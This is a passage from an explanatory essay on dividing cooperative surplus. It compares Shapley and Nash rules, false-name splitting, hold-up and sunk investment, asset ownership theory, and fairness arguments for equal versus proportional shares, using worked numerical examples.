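Dütting and colleagues show that when the effects add up, each recommender's Shapley value is half of what that recommender adds. Here the seller makes 20 alone and the recommenders add 30 and 10, so the fees are 15 and 5 and the seller keeps 40. By additivity, the game is the sum of the seller's own 20 and two separate two-party projects, each split evenly. Nash's rule gives each party a third of the surplus of 40, so each recommender gets 13.3, which is more than the 10 the weaker one adds. The seller and the stronger recommender would get 46.7 between them, but they could make 50 without the weaker one.

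Dütting and colleagues conclude that Nash's rule is a poor guide to fees when there is more than one recommender. The objection is strongest when one of them adds almost nothing and still gets the same fee. It is weaker when the recommenders depend on each other. If the chance rises by 0.3 only when both recommend the product, Nash's rule and Shapley's both give them 10 each. If either recommendation alone is enough, Nash's rule gives them 10 each, Shapley's gives them 5 each, and the core gives them nothing, since the seller can always drop one.

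### Who counts as one party

When Ana spoke for two partners whom the project needed, counting them separately raised her side's share from 50 to 66.7. A party may also be able to raise its share by splitting its assets between legal entities. Suppose an owner and a worker, both indispensable, run a workshop that earns 100, and the owner puts the building in one company's name and the machines in another's. If both companies count as parties, the owner's share also rises to 66.7, and the worker loses 16.7 although nothing in the workshop has changed.

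Adding more workers wouldn't change the owner's fraction of the gain. If ten workers each add 10, Shapley's rule treats each worker's 10 as a separate game with the owner. The owner gets half of each 10 if counted as one party and two thirds if counted as two.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, studied this problem for people who sell data for training machine-learning models and can open several accounts. They proved that no payment rule can give every reported account its Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains by splitting. Their proof is the workshop example, in which Shapley's rule must pay the owner half before the split and two thirds after. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, established that the Shapley value is immune to manipulation, but this doesn't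 contradict the proof because their result concerns how a fixed set of players might shift worth among themselves.

Splitting can also reduce a player's share. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) covers both gains and losses from splitting in games where players can hold different numbers of votes. Suppose Ana and Ben have two votes each, and a decision worth 100 to them needs all four. If Ana gives one of her votes to a stand-in, all three voters are indispensable and her side's share rises from 50 to 66.7. If the decision needs only three votes, Ana and Ben are still both indispensable before the split. Afterward, Ben needs only one of her two voters, and her side's share falls from 50 to 33.3. Whether splitting helps therefore depends on whether the pieces need each other or can replace each other.

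In the second situation, people gain by hiding what they have. Dütting and colleagues consider recommenders who use different arguments to persuade a buyer. Suppose a sale worth 100 requires one argument that the first recommender knows and either of two that the second knows. If the seller pays for each argument by its Shapley value, the second recommender gets 33.3 by using both arguments and 50 by hiding one. An "anonymity-proof" version of the value removes this incentive. It fixes each argument's weight from the full list of possible arguments, then divides the proceeds in proportion to the weights of those actually used. Hiding one argument would then cut the second recommender's share from 33.3 to 20. However, the seller must know the full list beforehand.

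The most direct reply to the workshop example is to count only parties who can decide separately. If one person owns the building and another owns the machines, either can close the workshop, and 33.3 each reasonably describes their positions. If one person controls both companies, the companies will never disagree and should count as one party. Burnat and Davidson take this view, calling their theorem "a boundary result, not a rejection of Shapley". They compute the Shapley value for clusters of accounts that evidence links to each other. Copies of the same data are fairly easy to spot, but if a seller divides the data cleanly, nothing in the data links the accounts, and the buyer needs something like identity checks.

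Some other replies try to make splitting unprofitable. Registering a company costs money, and each new one adds less to the owner's share. With one worker, the second company adds 16.7, the third 8.3 and the fourth 5, so a fee of 10 would stop the owner at two. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call the splitting of groups a "shell company attack" and propose a way to value groups that withstands it. The Banzhaf value, a different measure of contribution, gives every coalition the same weight. Under it, the two companies and the worker get 25 each, so the owner gains nothing from the split, but the remaining 25 of the 100 goes to nobody. Some people see this problem as a reason to prefer shares proportional to contributions.

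Conversely, Ana's two partners get less if they merge and bargain as one party. This is called the joint-bargaining paradox because people usually join forces to get more. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, propose a version of Nash's rule in which a coalition is a single institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members.

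Under Shapley's rule, partners who could otherwise replace each other gain by joining forces. Ben and Carl get a total of 36.7 when they compete for the same place. If they agree that neither will work with Ana without the other's consent, they become one indispensable party and get 50, with the extra 13.3 coming from Ana's share. Splitting that extra evenly would give Ben 30 and Carl 20, even though Carl still wouldn't do any work.

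## Who pays for the investment

So far the project has sold for 100 and cost nothing to make. Suppose it now needs 70 worth of materials and equipment, of which Ana pays 60 and Ben pays 10. Only the two of them are involved, neither can make anything alone, and both value money linearly. The project is still worth doing because it leaves 30 after costs, but how they share the 30 depends on whether they agree on the division before or after they spend the 70.

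### Gross, net and sunk

The project's gross worth is the 100 it brings in, and its net worth is the 30 left after costs. A cost is sunk if the person who paid it can't recover it, whether or not the parties agree.

The simplest calculation uses gross worth, which leaves out the costs. Each party alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth 100, so each gets 50 of the revenue. Ana paid 60 and Ben paid 10, so Ana loses 10 and Ben gains 40.

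If nobody has spent anything yet, the costs are avoidable, because a party that drops out saves the money. Each party alone is then worth 0 and the pair is worth 30. Each gains 15, so Ana must receive 75 of the revenue and Ben 25.

If the talks broke down after both had paid, Ana would have −60 and Ben −10. The pair's net worth is still 30, so the surplus is $30 + 60 + 10 = 100$. Each gets half of it, so Ana ends up with $-60 + 50 = -10$ and Ben with $-10 + 50 = 40$, as in the gross calculation.

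| Worths entered | Ana alone | Ben alone | Pair | Ana's profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Net, costs avoidable | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Net, costs sunk | −60 | −10 | 30 | −10 | 40 |

Nash's rule gives the same answers if the disagreement point equals the stand-alone worths in each row, because it then also splits the surplus equally. In the last row, Ana accepts a loss of 10 because she would lose 60 if she refused. She would not have accepted that loss before paying for the investment.

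Both rules account for costs only through the numbers entered, and each has a place for them, the stand-alone worths in Shapley's rule and the disagreement point in Nash's. Someone who enters the sale price as the pair's worth for Shapley's rule, and the parties' profits for Nash's, gets a 50–50 division of the revenue from Shapley's and 75–25 from Nash's. This can make it seem that only Nash's rule takes costs into account, but entering profits for Shapley's rule and revenue for Nash's would give the opposite impression. The two divisions differ because 50–50 is right for a negotiation held after the money has been spent, and 75–25 for one held before.

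The two parties need not pay at the same time. If Ana has already bought the equipment but Ben hasn't yet spent his 10, the stand-alone worths are −60 and 0, the surplus is 90, and Ana ends up with −15 and Ben with 45. She does 5 worse than when both have paid, because Ben can still save his 10 by leaving. If Ben pays first and Ana hasn't spent anything, she gains 20 and he gains 10. Each would like the other to pay first, so a profitable project may never start.

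Costs can also be partly sunk. If Ana could resell the unused equipment for 40, a breakdown would leave her with −20 instead of −60. With an agreement, she would then earn a profit of 10 and Ben 20. Each unit she could recover raises her profit by half a unit, even though she resells nothing if they agree.

### Why a sunk cost stays with whoever paid it

Shapley's additivity axiom explains the difference between the two kinds of cost. When the costs are sunk, the game with worths −60, −10 and 30 is the sum of two games: the sale of the project, with worths 0, 0 and 100, and the bills, with worths −60, −10 and −70. In the game of bills, Ana lowers the worth of any coalition she joins by 60 and Ben by 10, so their values are −60 and −10. Adding the 50 that each gets from the sale gives Ana −10 and Ben 40.

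When the costs are avoidable, the bills form a game in which each party alone has a worth of 0 and the two together have a worth of −70, because neither has a bill unless they go ahead together. The parties are interchangeable, so each bears 35. Ana pays the suppliers 60 and Ben pays them 10, so he owes her 25, which is why the revenue splits 75 to 25. Under both rules, the parties share equally any cost that depends on their cooperation, whoever pays the supplier, but a cost that one party bears regardless stays with that party.

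If no agreement can change a bill, the parties have nothing to negotiate about it, just as they have nothing to negotiate about the 20 that Ana could make alone. This use of additivity is therefore hard to object to. Nash's assumption that utilities can be rescaled gives the same result.

Sunk costs can affect the division if utility is not linear. Let Ben's utility be the square root of all the money he has, with savings of 20. Nash's rule then gives him 43.8 of the 100 in revenue. If he has already spent 10 of his savings on the project, he gets only 41.8, because he is poorer and fears a breakdown more. The investment therefore costs him about 12 in all. Outside the model, a sunk cost could also affect the division if Ben feels that he owes Ana something for her investment of 60, but this would favour the investor.

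### Hold-up

If Ana expects to lose 10, she won't put in the 60, and they miss out on a project that would have left them 30 in total. This is an extreme case of hold-up, in which a party underinvests because it expects the other to take part of the return after the cost is sunk. More often the investor still invests, but too little.

To see how far investment falls short, suppose Ana chooses how much to invest, an investment of $i$ brings in $20\sqrt{i}$, and Ben's contribution is essential but costs him nothing. The total gain is $20\sqrt{i} - i$. An extra unit of investment brings in about $10/\sqrt{i}$, which is more than its cost of 1 until $i$ reaches 100. The total gain is therefore largest at $i = 100$, where the revenue is 200 and the gain is 100.

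If Ana and Ben divide the revenue only after she has invested, both rules give each of them half. Ana's profit is then $10\sqrt{i} - i$. An extra unit of investment brings her only $5/\sqrt{i}$ in revenue, so she stops at $i = 25$.

| Ana invests | Revenue | Total gain | Ana's profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80 | 64 | 24 | 40 |
| 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 49 | 140 | 91 | 21 | 70 |
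| 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Ben wants her to invest 100 because his profit would double. He could promise to let her keep more of the revenue, but once she has spent the money he does better by asking for half of the revenue, and she knows that.

The efficiency axioms don't prevent this, because Ana and Ben do divide the whole 100. The 25 they lose was never produced. The loss comes from an investment that Ana made alone, before the bargaining that the rules describe.

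A larger share for the investor reduces the loss. If Ana keeps a fraction $s$ of the revenue, she invests $100s^2$, so a bargaining weight of 0.7 would lead her to invest 49 and raise the total gain to 91. This works less well when both parties invest. Suppose Ben can also invest an amount $j$, which adds $20\sqrt{j}$ to the revenue. The total gain is largest, at 200, when each invests 100. If each keeps half the revenue, each invests 25 and the total gain is 150. If Ana keeps 70%, she invests 49 and Ben only 9, and the total gain falls to 142. Their shares can't add up to more than the whole revenue, so no division gives both of them the full return on their investments.

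How far to tilt the division depends on how much each party's investment adds. If Ben's investment adds only $10\sqrt{j}$, the total gain is largest when Ana keeps 80% of the revenue. This percentage is based only on incentives to invest, and the share Ana deserves for having invested could easily be different.

### Agreeing beforehand

The parties could solve this problem by agreeing on the division before Ana invests. If only she invests, they could sign a contract under which she puts in 100 and receives 150 of the 200, so that each gains 50. This is the same avoidable-cost calculation, applied to a net worth of 100.

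A court would have to be able to check that she really invested 100, which is easy for a machine and hard for care or effort. But the contract may not need to mention her investment. Suppose it describes exactly what Ben has to do and pays him a fixed 50 for it. Ana keeps everything else, so each extra unit of revenue is hers, and she chooses to invest 100. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, proved a general version of this for two firms. If a contract can fix the later production decisions, each manager makes the best investment even when no contract can specify the investments. (This is Oliver Hart, not the Sergiu Hart who worked with Mas-Colell.)

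The later decisions are hard to describe in a contract. Grossman and Hart give the example of a power station built next to a coal mine. Its boiler works badly if the coal is impure, but there are many possible impurities, and nobody can list them all in advance with a remedy for each. If the coal turns out to have too much ash, the owners of the station and the mine have to negotiate. Likewise, if Ana and Ben's project turns out to need something from Ben that the contract didn't cover, he can ask for half the revenue in return for doing it.

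Hart (2009), in *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, finds that fixed prices can cause problems even when investment is not an issue. A fixed price works well in normal times, because the parties have nothing to argue about. When the value or the cost is exceptional, one party holds up the other, and they damage the relationship by withholding cooperation. In Ana's case, a fixed 50 might satisfy Ben if the project sells for 200 as planned, but if it sells for 1,000, he has a strong reason to look for a gap in the contract.

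Ana could also buy the right to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Noncontractible Investments and Reference Points* (Hart 2011) shows that giving the investor this right is enough to secure the investment when the parties can't renegotiate and don't retaliate by cooperating less well. Ana would then keep almost all the revenue, so she would invest 100, and Ben would want to be paid beforehand for giving up his share. Renegotiation is hard to rule out, though, because if Ben refuses her offer, the 200 is still available and both would want to keep negotiating.

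### Sharing the cost

Another remedy is for Ben to pay half of Ana's bills as they arise. Her profit becomes $10\sqrt{i} - \tfrac{1}{2}i$, and she invests 100, because halving her cost cancels the effect of halving her revenue. If Ben covers only a fifth of the cost, she invests about 39. In the project that costs 70, he would pay 25 of Ana's 60 beforehand, and splitting the revenue evenly afterwards would leave each with a profit of 15.

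The payment has to depend on what Ana spends. If Ben gave her a fixed 25 in advance, she would keep it and still invest 25, because the gift doesn't change what an extra unit of investment brings her.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, rule out both cost sharing and revenue sharing in their model, and explain when this is realistic. Investments may consist of effort and training, which no outsider can measure. The parties may also hide revenue, or take it as perks that don't appear in the accounts. Even if the revenue is visible, a party can reopen the division by threatening to withhold trade or supply something unsuitable. An agreement to split revenue 80–20 is of little use to Ana if Ben can refuse to finish the work until she gives him half.

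Suppose a contract or cost sharing is workable and raises the total gain from 75 to 100. How Ana and Ben divide the 100 depends on what happens if they fail to agree on the contract. If they would drop the project, the disagreement point is $(0, 0)$ and each gets 50. But Ana would still gain 25 by investing without a contract, and Ben would gain 50. If she would invest anyway, the disagreement point is $(25, 50)$, and Ana gets 37.5 and Ben 62.5. Ben's ability to hold her up later is then worth 12.5 to him, even though the contract prevents him from using it.

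### Owning the assets

Grossman and Hart define ownership of an asset as the right to make the decisions about it that contracts don't cover. If a publisher has ordered a certain number of copies and then wants another print run, the owner of the press decides whether to allow it. Grossman and Hart describe a firm as the assets it owns, so one firm buys another to acquire these rights.

In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers first agree on who owns what, then each invests, and then they decide how to use the assets. If they can't agree on the use, each owner uses its own assets in the way that suits it best. They can always do better by agreeing, and Grossman and Hart assume that they split the improvement 50:50, which is the Nash bargaining solution with the no-agreement payoffs as the disagreement point. Ownership doesn't change this 50:50 rule, and it strengthens the owner's position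 only by improving what the owner would get without an agreement.

Suppose the project uses a press, and that with the press Ana could also make something simpler alone, worth $8\sqrt{i}$. If she owns it, her share after investing is

$$8\sqrt{i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(20\sqrt{i} - 8\sqrt{i}\bigr) = 14\sqrt{i}.$$

Ana now invests 49 instead of 25. The total gain is 91, of which she gets 49 and Ben gets 42. Ana is 24 better off than before and Ben is 8 worse off, so if Ben owned the press and had no other use for it, selling it to Ana at any price between 8 and 24 would make both of them better off.

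An extra unit invested adds $10/\sqrt{i}$ to what the two can make together and $4/\sqrt{i}$ to what Ana can make alone. She receives half of each, and stops when they add up to the one unit she spends:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{10}{\sqrt{i}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4}{\sqrt{i}} = 1.$$

Grossman and Hart stress that half the weight in Ana's investment decision falls on an outcome that never occurs. She never makes the simpler product, but the prospect of being able to make it determines a large part of her investment.

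What Ana could earn alone can also push her investment too high. Suppose that she would earn $24\sqrt{i} - 50$ alone, so that her own product depends more on her investment than the joint one does but has a fixed cost of 50. Her share is then $22\sqrt{i} - 25$, and she invests 121. The project brings in 220, slightly more than the 214 she could earn alone, but the total gain after subtracting her investment is 99, because the last 21 units she invested added only 20. In Grossman and Hart's model, a firm that controls both firms' assets tends to overinvest, while the manager who has lost control underinvests. With separate ownership, both are likely to invest at a moderate level. One firm should therefore buy the other when its own investment matters much more, and the firms should stay separate when both investments matter.

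Grossman and Hart apply their theory to insurance, where the important asset is the list of clients. An agent who works hard to keep clients earns most of the reward later, through commissions on renewals. If the company owns the list, it can raise its prices or neglect a region, and the agent loses the commissions when the clients leave. An agent who owns the list can take those clients to another insurer. Agents should therefore own the list where renewals depend on their efforts. Grossman and Hart report that agents who own their lists bring in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where policies are short, but only about 12% in life insurance, where customers rarely switch. This pattern is modest evidence for the theory, since the two businesses differ in many other ways.

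### The same theory with Shapley's rule

Hart and Moore extend the theory to any number of people, including employees who own nothing. They assume that each person bears the cost of their own investment and that people divide the later gain according to their Shapley values, since an equal split between two managers doesn't cover larger groups. They also define ownership more narrowly, as the right to exclude others from an asset.

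Using Shapley's rule instead of Nash's doesn't change the bargaining between two parties. Hart and Moore's condition for the investment of a manager who deals with one other also gives half the weight to the joint return and half to the manager's return alone, so Ana again invests 49 if she owns the press. The two papers reach different conclusions about overinvestment because of an assumption about production, not the choice of bargaining rule. Hart and Moore assume that the marginal return on an investment never falls when more people and assets join in. That rules out a case like $24\sqrt{i} - 50$, so everyone underinvests, whoever owns the assets.

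Shapley's rule is needed once a third person can block the project. In Hart and Moore's main example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that a tycoon would pay 240 to enjoy on a yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. The chef then expects a third of the 240, which is 80, and doesn't learn the cuisine because that is less than it costs. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, because the skipper is easy to replace. The chef then expects 120 and learns the cuisine. The chef would also learn it if the chef owned the yacht.

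If the skipper counts as a party, Nash's rule for three people would give the chef 80 in every case, whoever owns the yacht. To get Hart and Moore's result from Nash's rule, someone has to leave the skipper out once he is unnecessary. Shapley's rule doesn't need this adjustment, because a skipper who neither owns the yacht nor has a special skill adds nothing to any coalition, so it gives him nothing.

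The same reasoning applies to Ana and Ben if a landlord owns the only workshop where they can do the project. Ana expects a third of the revenue, so she invests about 11, and the total gain is about 56. If either Ana or Ben buys the workshop, Ana's share goes back to half, her investment to 25 and the total gain to 75. It doesn't matter which of them buys it, because she needs Ben's agreement anyway. Hart and Moore's general rule is that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it, even if they invest nothing. When everyone is indispensable, ownership makes no difference, so it can't solve hold-up in the original project, where neither Ana nor Ben could make anything alone. Ownership helps Ana only if the asset, like the press, lets her do something without Ben.

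Hart and Moore also conclude that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset. If Ana and Ben owned the press jointly and neither could use it without the other's consent, Ana would have nothing to fall back on and would again invest 25. They point out that this conclusion depends on the investments improving people's skills. If two people build a physical asset to sell, and one of them will own it and keep the proceeds, the other has no reason to work on it. Blonski and Herbold, in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, look for the conditions under which joint ownership gives partners the best incentives to cooperate. For patient partners, one such condition is that transaction costs would prevent an efficient reallocation of the assets later.

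### When the asset only sets a floor

The analysis so far treats what Ana could earn with the press as her stand-alone worth. If she has to break off the talks for good to use the press, the haggling models with impatient bargainers suggest that these earnings act only as a floor on what she gets. Half of the joint revenue is $10\sqrt{i}$, which is always more than $8\sqrt{i}$, so the floor never has any effect. Ana gets half and invests 25, as if she didn't own the press.

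A more valuable alternative does affect her share and investment. If she could earn $12\sqrt{i}$ alone, the floor would always apply, so she would receive $12\sqrt{i}$ and invest 36. If the same alternative were instead treated as her stand-alone worth, she would receive $16\sqrt{i}$ and invest 64.

| Ana could earn alone | Investment, entered as stand-alone worth | Total gain | Investment, treated as floor | Total gain |
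|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| $8\sqrt{i}$ | 49 | 91 | 25 | 75 |
| $12\sqrt{i}$ | 64 | 96 | 36 | 84 |

De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, applied this to the theory of ownership. If managers can pursue other work while they negotiate, the results of Grossman, Hart and Moore hold. If taking the best alternative ends the talks, someone with an important investment to make sometimes shouldn't own the assets involved. Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, similarly found that losing an asset can make its former owner invest more. He traces the disagreement with the earlier papers to the difference between a threat point and an outside option.

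De Meza and Lockwood (2003), in *Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, show the reversal with a version of the yacht example. A skipper and a chef can run a cruise that brings in 80, or 100 if the skipper first spends 11 studying the charts. With the yacht, the skipper alone could earn 50, or 60 after studying. Without it, the skipper could earn 20 whether or not they study. The chef alone could earn 50 with the yacht and 20 without.

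| How the alternatives count | Skipper's return on studying if the skipper owns the yacht | Skipper's return on studying if the chef owns the yacht |
|---|---|---|
| As stand-alone worths | 70 − 55 = 15 | 35 − 25 = 10 |
| As floors | 60 − 50 = 10 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

Studying costs 11, so the skipper studies only when the return is 15 or 20. The skipper should own the yacht if the alternatives are treated as stand-alone worths, and the chef should own it if they are treated as floors. A skipper who owns the yacht and whose floor applies gets exactly what the yacht would earn elsewhere, so the rest of the extra revenue goes to the chef. When the chef owns the yacht, the chef gets a fixed 50 and the skipper gets all the extra revenue.

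Hart and Moore listed conditions under which most of their results would hold with a different rule for dividing the gain. One condition, which they called strong, is that a party's share never becomes less responsive to one coalition's worth when another coalition's worth rises. A floor violates this condition because once Ana's alternative is worth more than half the joint revenue, her share no longer depends on that revenue.

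De Meza and Lockwood show that under fairly weak assumptions, a manager whose alternatives act as floors invests most when owning nothing. They find it implausible that owners are normally less motivated than non-owners, and look for the explanation in investments that stay with the asset. Suppose the skipper also modifies the keel so the yacht can reach more ports, which raises the cost of the total investment from 11 to 16. The better keel would be worth 10 to whoever owned the yacht if the two parted. Joint revenue still rises from 80 to 100.

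If the chef owns the yacht, the investment now raises the chef's floor from 50 to 60. The skipper's share rises from 30 to 40, a return of 10 on a cost of 16, so the skipper doesn't invest. If the skipper owns the yacht, the skipper's floor rises from 50 to 70, a return of 20, so the skipper invests. Ownership again gives the skipper a reason to invest, even though the alternatives are only floors, because an owner who leaves keeps the keel.

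The procedure can also restore the earlier result. De Meza and Lockwood note that if a coin toss picks one party to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, each expects the equal split of the surplus, even when the alternatives are available only to someone who leaves. With the press worth $8\sqrt{i}$ to her, Ana would get $20\sqrt{i}$ if she made the offer and $8\sqrt{i}$ if Ben did. This averages $14\sqrt{i}$, so she would invest 49. They doubt that this procedure is easy to justify, and in a long relationship it probably isn't, since either side can make another offer the next day.

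## When each split is called fair

People judge a division by whether it is fair as well as by how it affects investment. Suppose that Ana could make 40 alone and Ben 10, and that together they make 100. The surplus is 50, and both rules give Ana 65 and Ben 35. The usual argument that this is fair has three steps:

- Ana has 40 and Ben has 10 without any agreement, so all they have to divide is the extra 50.
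- Neither can produce any of the 50 without the other, so they are equally necessary to it.
- People who are equally necessary to a gain should share it equally.

### Where the argument appears

In *Split the Pie*, Nalebuff (2023) advises negotiators to split the gain from cooperating equally, as he has also done with Adam Brandenburger. In his example, Anju can earn 1% on her $5,000, or $50, and Bharat can earn 2% on his $20,000, or $400. If they pool their money, they earn 3%, or $750. Most people suggest paying each saver 3%, which gives Anju $150 and Bharat $600. Nalebuff instead splits the $300 that pooling adds equally, because the two are "equally needed" to earn it. Anju then ends up with $200 and Bharat with $550.

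In 1980 Roger Myerson turned equal gains into an axiom, which Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) call balanced contributions in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*. It requires that any two players gain or lose the same amount from each other's presence, as in Carl's case. Here each would lose 25 if the other left. Only the Shapley value has this property in larger groups, so someone who accepts equal gains between any two people has a reason to accept Shapley's rule for everyone. For two parties, the axiom is just the equal surplus split written as an equation, so it gives anyone who doubts that split no new reason to accept it.

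A much older version comes from the Talmud, the collection of Jewish law and commentary. Two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The ruling gives them three quarters and one quarter. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, explain that the person who claims half concedes the other half, so the two split only the disputed half equally. If the garment is worth 100, they get 75 and 25. Dividing it in proportion to their claims would give them 66.7 and 33.3.

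When neither claim exceeds the value $E$, the person claiming $c_1$ against $c_2$ receives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(E + c_1 - c_2).$$

This formula applies to Ana and Ben if each claims everything that would be lost without them. Ana claims 90, because Ben could make only 10 alone, and Ben claims 60. Ana concedes 10, Ben concedes 40, and they split the contested 50, again giving 65 and 35. Aumann and Maschler prove that the garment ruling always equals the equal surplus split of the corresponding game.

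The garment is a weaker precedent than the matching numbers make it seem. Two people who both say they own a garment can't both be right, so a judge who can't tell which one is can sensibly halve the disputed part. Moulin, in *Fair Distribution*, shows that a coin toss would have the same result on average. If the winner's claim is met first, the shares are either 100 and 0 or 50 and 50, which average 75 and 25. But there is no such doubt about Ana and Ben, since 90 does depend on her and 60 does depend on him, so halving needs a different justification. Aumann and Maschler notice a similar difference between the garment and a bankruptcy, where every creditor's claim is valid, but they don't think it rules out applying the principle.

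The Talmud does not support the Shapley value for larger groups. In another passage, three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate of 200 and receive 50, 75 and 75. Any two of them divide their combined amount as the garment ruling would. If a coalition's worth is whatever the other creditors would leave after taking their full claims, the Shapley value is 33.3, 83.3 and 83.3. The Talmud's division matches the nucleolus, a rule that makes the least satisfied coalition as well off as possible.

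### Where the steps can fail

Setting aside the 40 and the 10 assumes that the parties are entitled to them. Suppose Ben is as good at the work as Ana, and could make 40 alone if customers didn't refuse to buy from people of his background. Without that prejudice, the two would split the 100 evenly. With it, Ben gets 35, so losing 30 outside the project reduces his share of it by 15, even though Ana has done nothing wrong. Equal division would give him 50 in both cases.

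Two parties are equally necessary to their joint gain by definition, provided that the worths are right. Nalebuff describes a landlord who wanted to sell a house to his tenant, Nalebuff's mother. A direct sale would save an agent's fee of about $40,000, and the landlord thought he should keep most of that because the market was hot. Nalebuff answered that a hot market raises the price of the house but doesn't make the landlord any more necessary to the saving, and they split the saving. This is a good answer if she was the only buyer who would come without an agent. If others would have, the landlord could have saved the fee without her, so the surplus from dealing with her in particular was smaller than $40,000.

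Nalebuff goes further and says that both sides always have equal power in a negotiation. But in models of haggling, a more patient party gets more of the same surplus. His claim is better read as saying that patience shouldn't affect a fair split.

Necessity also depends only on what happens if someone withdraws completely. In the original project, where neither can make anything alone, suppose Ana works for 100 hours and Ben only signs a permit. Both are still necessary, so each still gets 50. Counting Ana's effort as a cost removes part of the unfairness. If she would need at least 40 to make the hours worthwhile, the net worth is 60, each gains 30, and she receives 70 of the revenue. But if she would do the work for nothing because she enjoys it, the split goes back to 50 each, and anyone who thinks work deserves a reward for its own sake will object.

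Moulin distinguishes four reasons for giving people unequal shares, and illustrates them with a story that goes back to Plato about four children and one flute. One child has hardly any toys (compensation), another has cleaned and repaired the flute (reward), a third has a father who owns it (prior right), and the fourth plays it best (fitness). The equal surplus split respects prior rights by starting from each party's stand-alone worth. It can reward effort to the extent that effort is a cost. It ignores need, so Ben gets the same share whether or not he can pay his rent.

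The step from equal necessity to equal shares relies on the symmetry axiom, so it fails if the parties differ in some other way that matters. A person who owns the only key to a workshop is as necessary as the person who works in it. Anyone who thinks the two deserve different shares has to deny that necessity is the right basis for dividing the gain.

### Three rules for the same 100

*A Dual Model of Cooperative Value* (Feldman, 2002) describes equal and proportional division as the two basic models of fairness. Proportional division splits the total in proportion to each party's stand-alone worth.

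| Rule | Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana gains | Ben gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Equal surplus split | 65 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| Proportional division | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

Ana can make 30 more than Ben outside the project. Equal division removes this gap, the equal surplus split keeps it at 30, and proportional division doubles it to 60 because the total is twice the sum of the stand-alone worths. If Ana's stand-alone worth rises to 60, she would refuse the 50 that equal division gives her. Moulin's version therefore gives each person at least what they could make alone and otherwise divides the total equally. Ana then gets 60 and Ben 40, the same shares as when her job offer counted only as an option she could leave for.

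Proportional division also gives Ana and Ben the same 100% gain over what each could make alone. Béal and colleagues show that this division follows from a proportional version of Myerson's axiom, under which Ana loses four times as much if Ben leaves as he loses if she leaves, because she could make four times as much alone.

Feldman derives the same shares from bargaining. Suppose one party makes a single offer, and if the other refuses, each gets what they can make alone. Ana would offer Ben 10 and keep 90, and Ben would offer her 40 and keep 60. If each is equally likely to make the offer, she expects 65. Feldman instead makes each party's chance of making the offer proportional to what that party expects to get. If Ana's chance is $p$, she expects $90p + 40(1-p)$, and this has to equal $100p$, so $p = 0.8$ and she expects 80. The model describes how a stronger party might come to dominate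 the talks, but it gives no reason to think that the stronger party should.

Béal and colleagues recommend proportional shares for a farming model that Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1967. Suppose Ana has 8 acres and Ben has 2. One person working all 10 acres would produce 50, two people would produce 100, and output is proportional to the land used. Ana alone would then produce 40, and Ben alone would produce 10. Dividing the 100 by acreage gives Ana 80 and Ben 20, which is simpler than Shapley's 65 and 35, and Béal and colleagues find it more appealing.

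Under the acreage rule, each owner keeps everything their own land yields when both work on it. Ben's help raises the yield of Ana's land from 40 to 80, while her help raises the yield of his from 10 to 20, and neither pays for the help. Ana gains much more from this exchange of labour than Ben. Under the equal surplus split, each pays half of what the other's help is worth, so Ana pays 20 and Ben pays 5. I would not call the acreage rule fairer unless land is the only contribution that counts.

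Proportional division works badly when a stand-alone worth is zero or close to it. If Ben's falls from 10 to 0, his share falls from 20 to nothing, although the surplus, now 60, still depends on him. If both are zero, as in the original project, the rule gives no division. If both are close to zero, trivial amounts determine the split. If Ana could make 2 cents alone and Ben 1 cent, she would get two thirds of the 100. The lecture notes *Surplus Division* give a similar case with costs. Two people who share an office need internet links that would cost 0 and 100 separately, and connecting both adds 20. Proportional division charges the whole 120 to the person whose link costs 100, while the equal surplus split charges 10 and 110.

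### Equal gains or equal rates of return

When Ana put 60 and Ben 10 into a project that brought in 100, and they agreed on the division beforehand, both rules gave each a profit of 15, a return of 25% for Ana and 150% for Ben. An equal rate of return, 42.9%, would give Ana a profit of 25.7 and Ben 4.3. Aumann and Maschler describe the idea behind proportional division in modern bankruptcy law as looking at "dollars rather than people", and investors often think the same way.

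The two views agree if each person's money can earn the same return separately. Suppose Ana's 60 and Ben's 10 would each earn 42.9% in a smaller project of the same kind. Then Ana could make a profit of 25.7 alone and Ben 4.3, the joint project adds nothing, and both rules give them those profits. The two views disagree only if the project needs both sums, because then Ben's 10 is as necessary as Ana's 60.

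Ana can still say that she has more money tied up and more to lose. The equal surplus split can count this as a cost. If each unit invested has to earn 10% to make up for the delay and the risk, the costs are 66 and 11, and the gain is 23. Ana then receives 77.5 and Ben 22.5, which raises her profit to 17.5 and cuts his to 12.5, but their rates of return are still far from equal.

### Immunity to transfers between contributors

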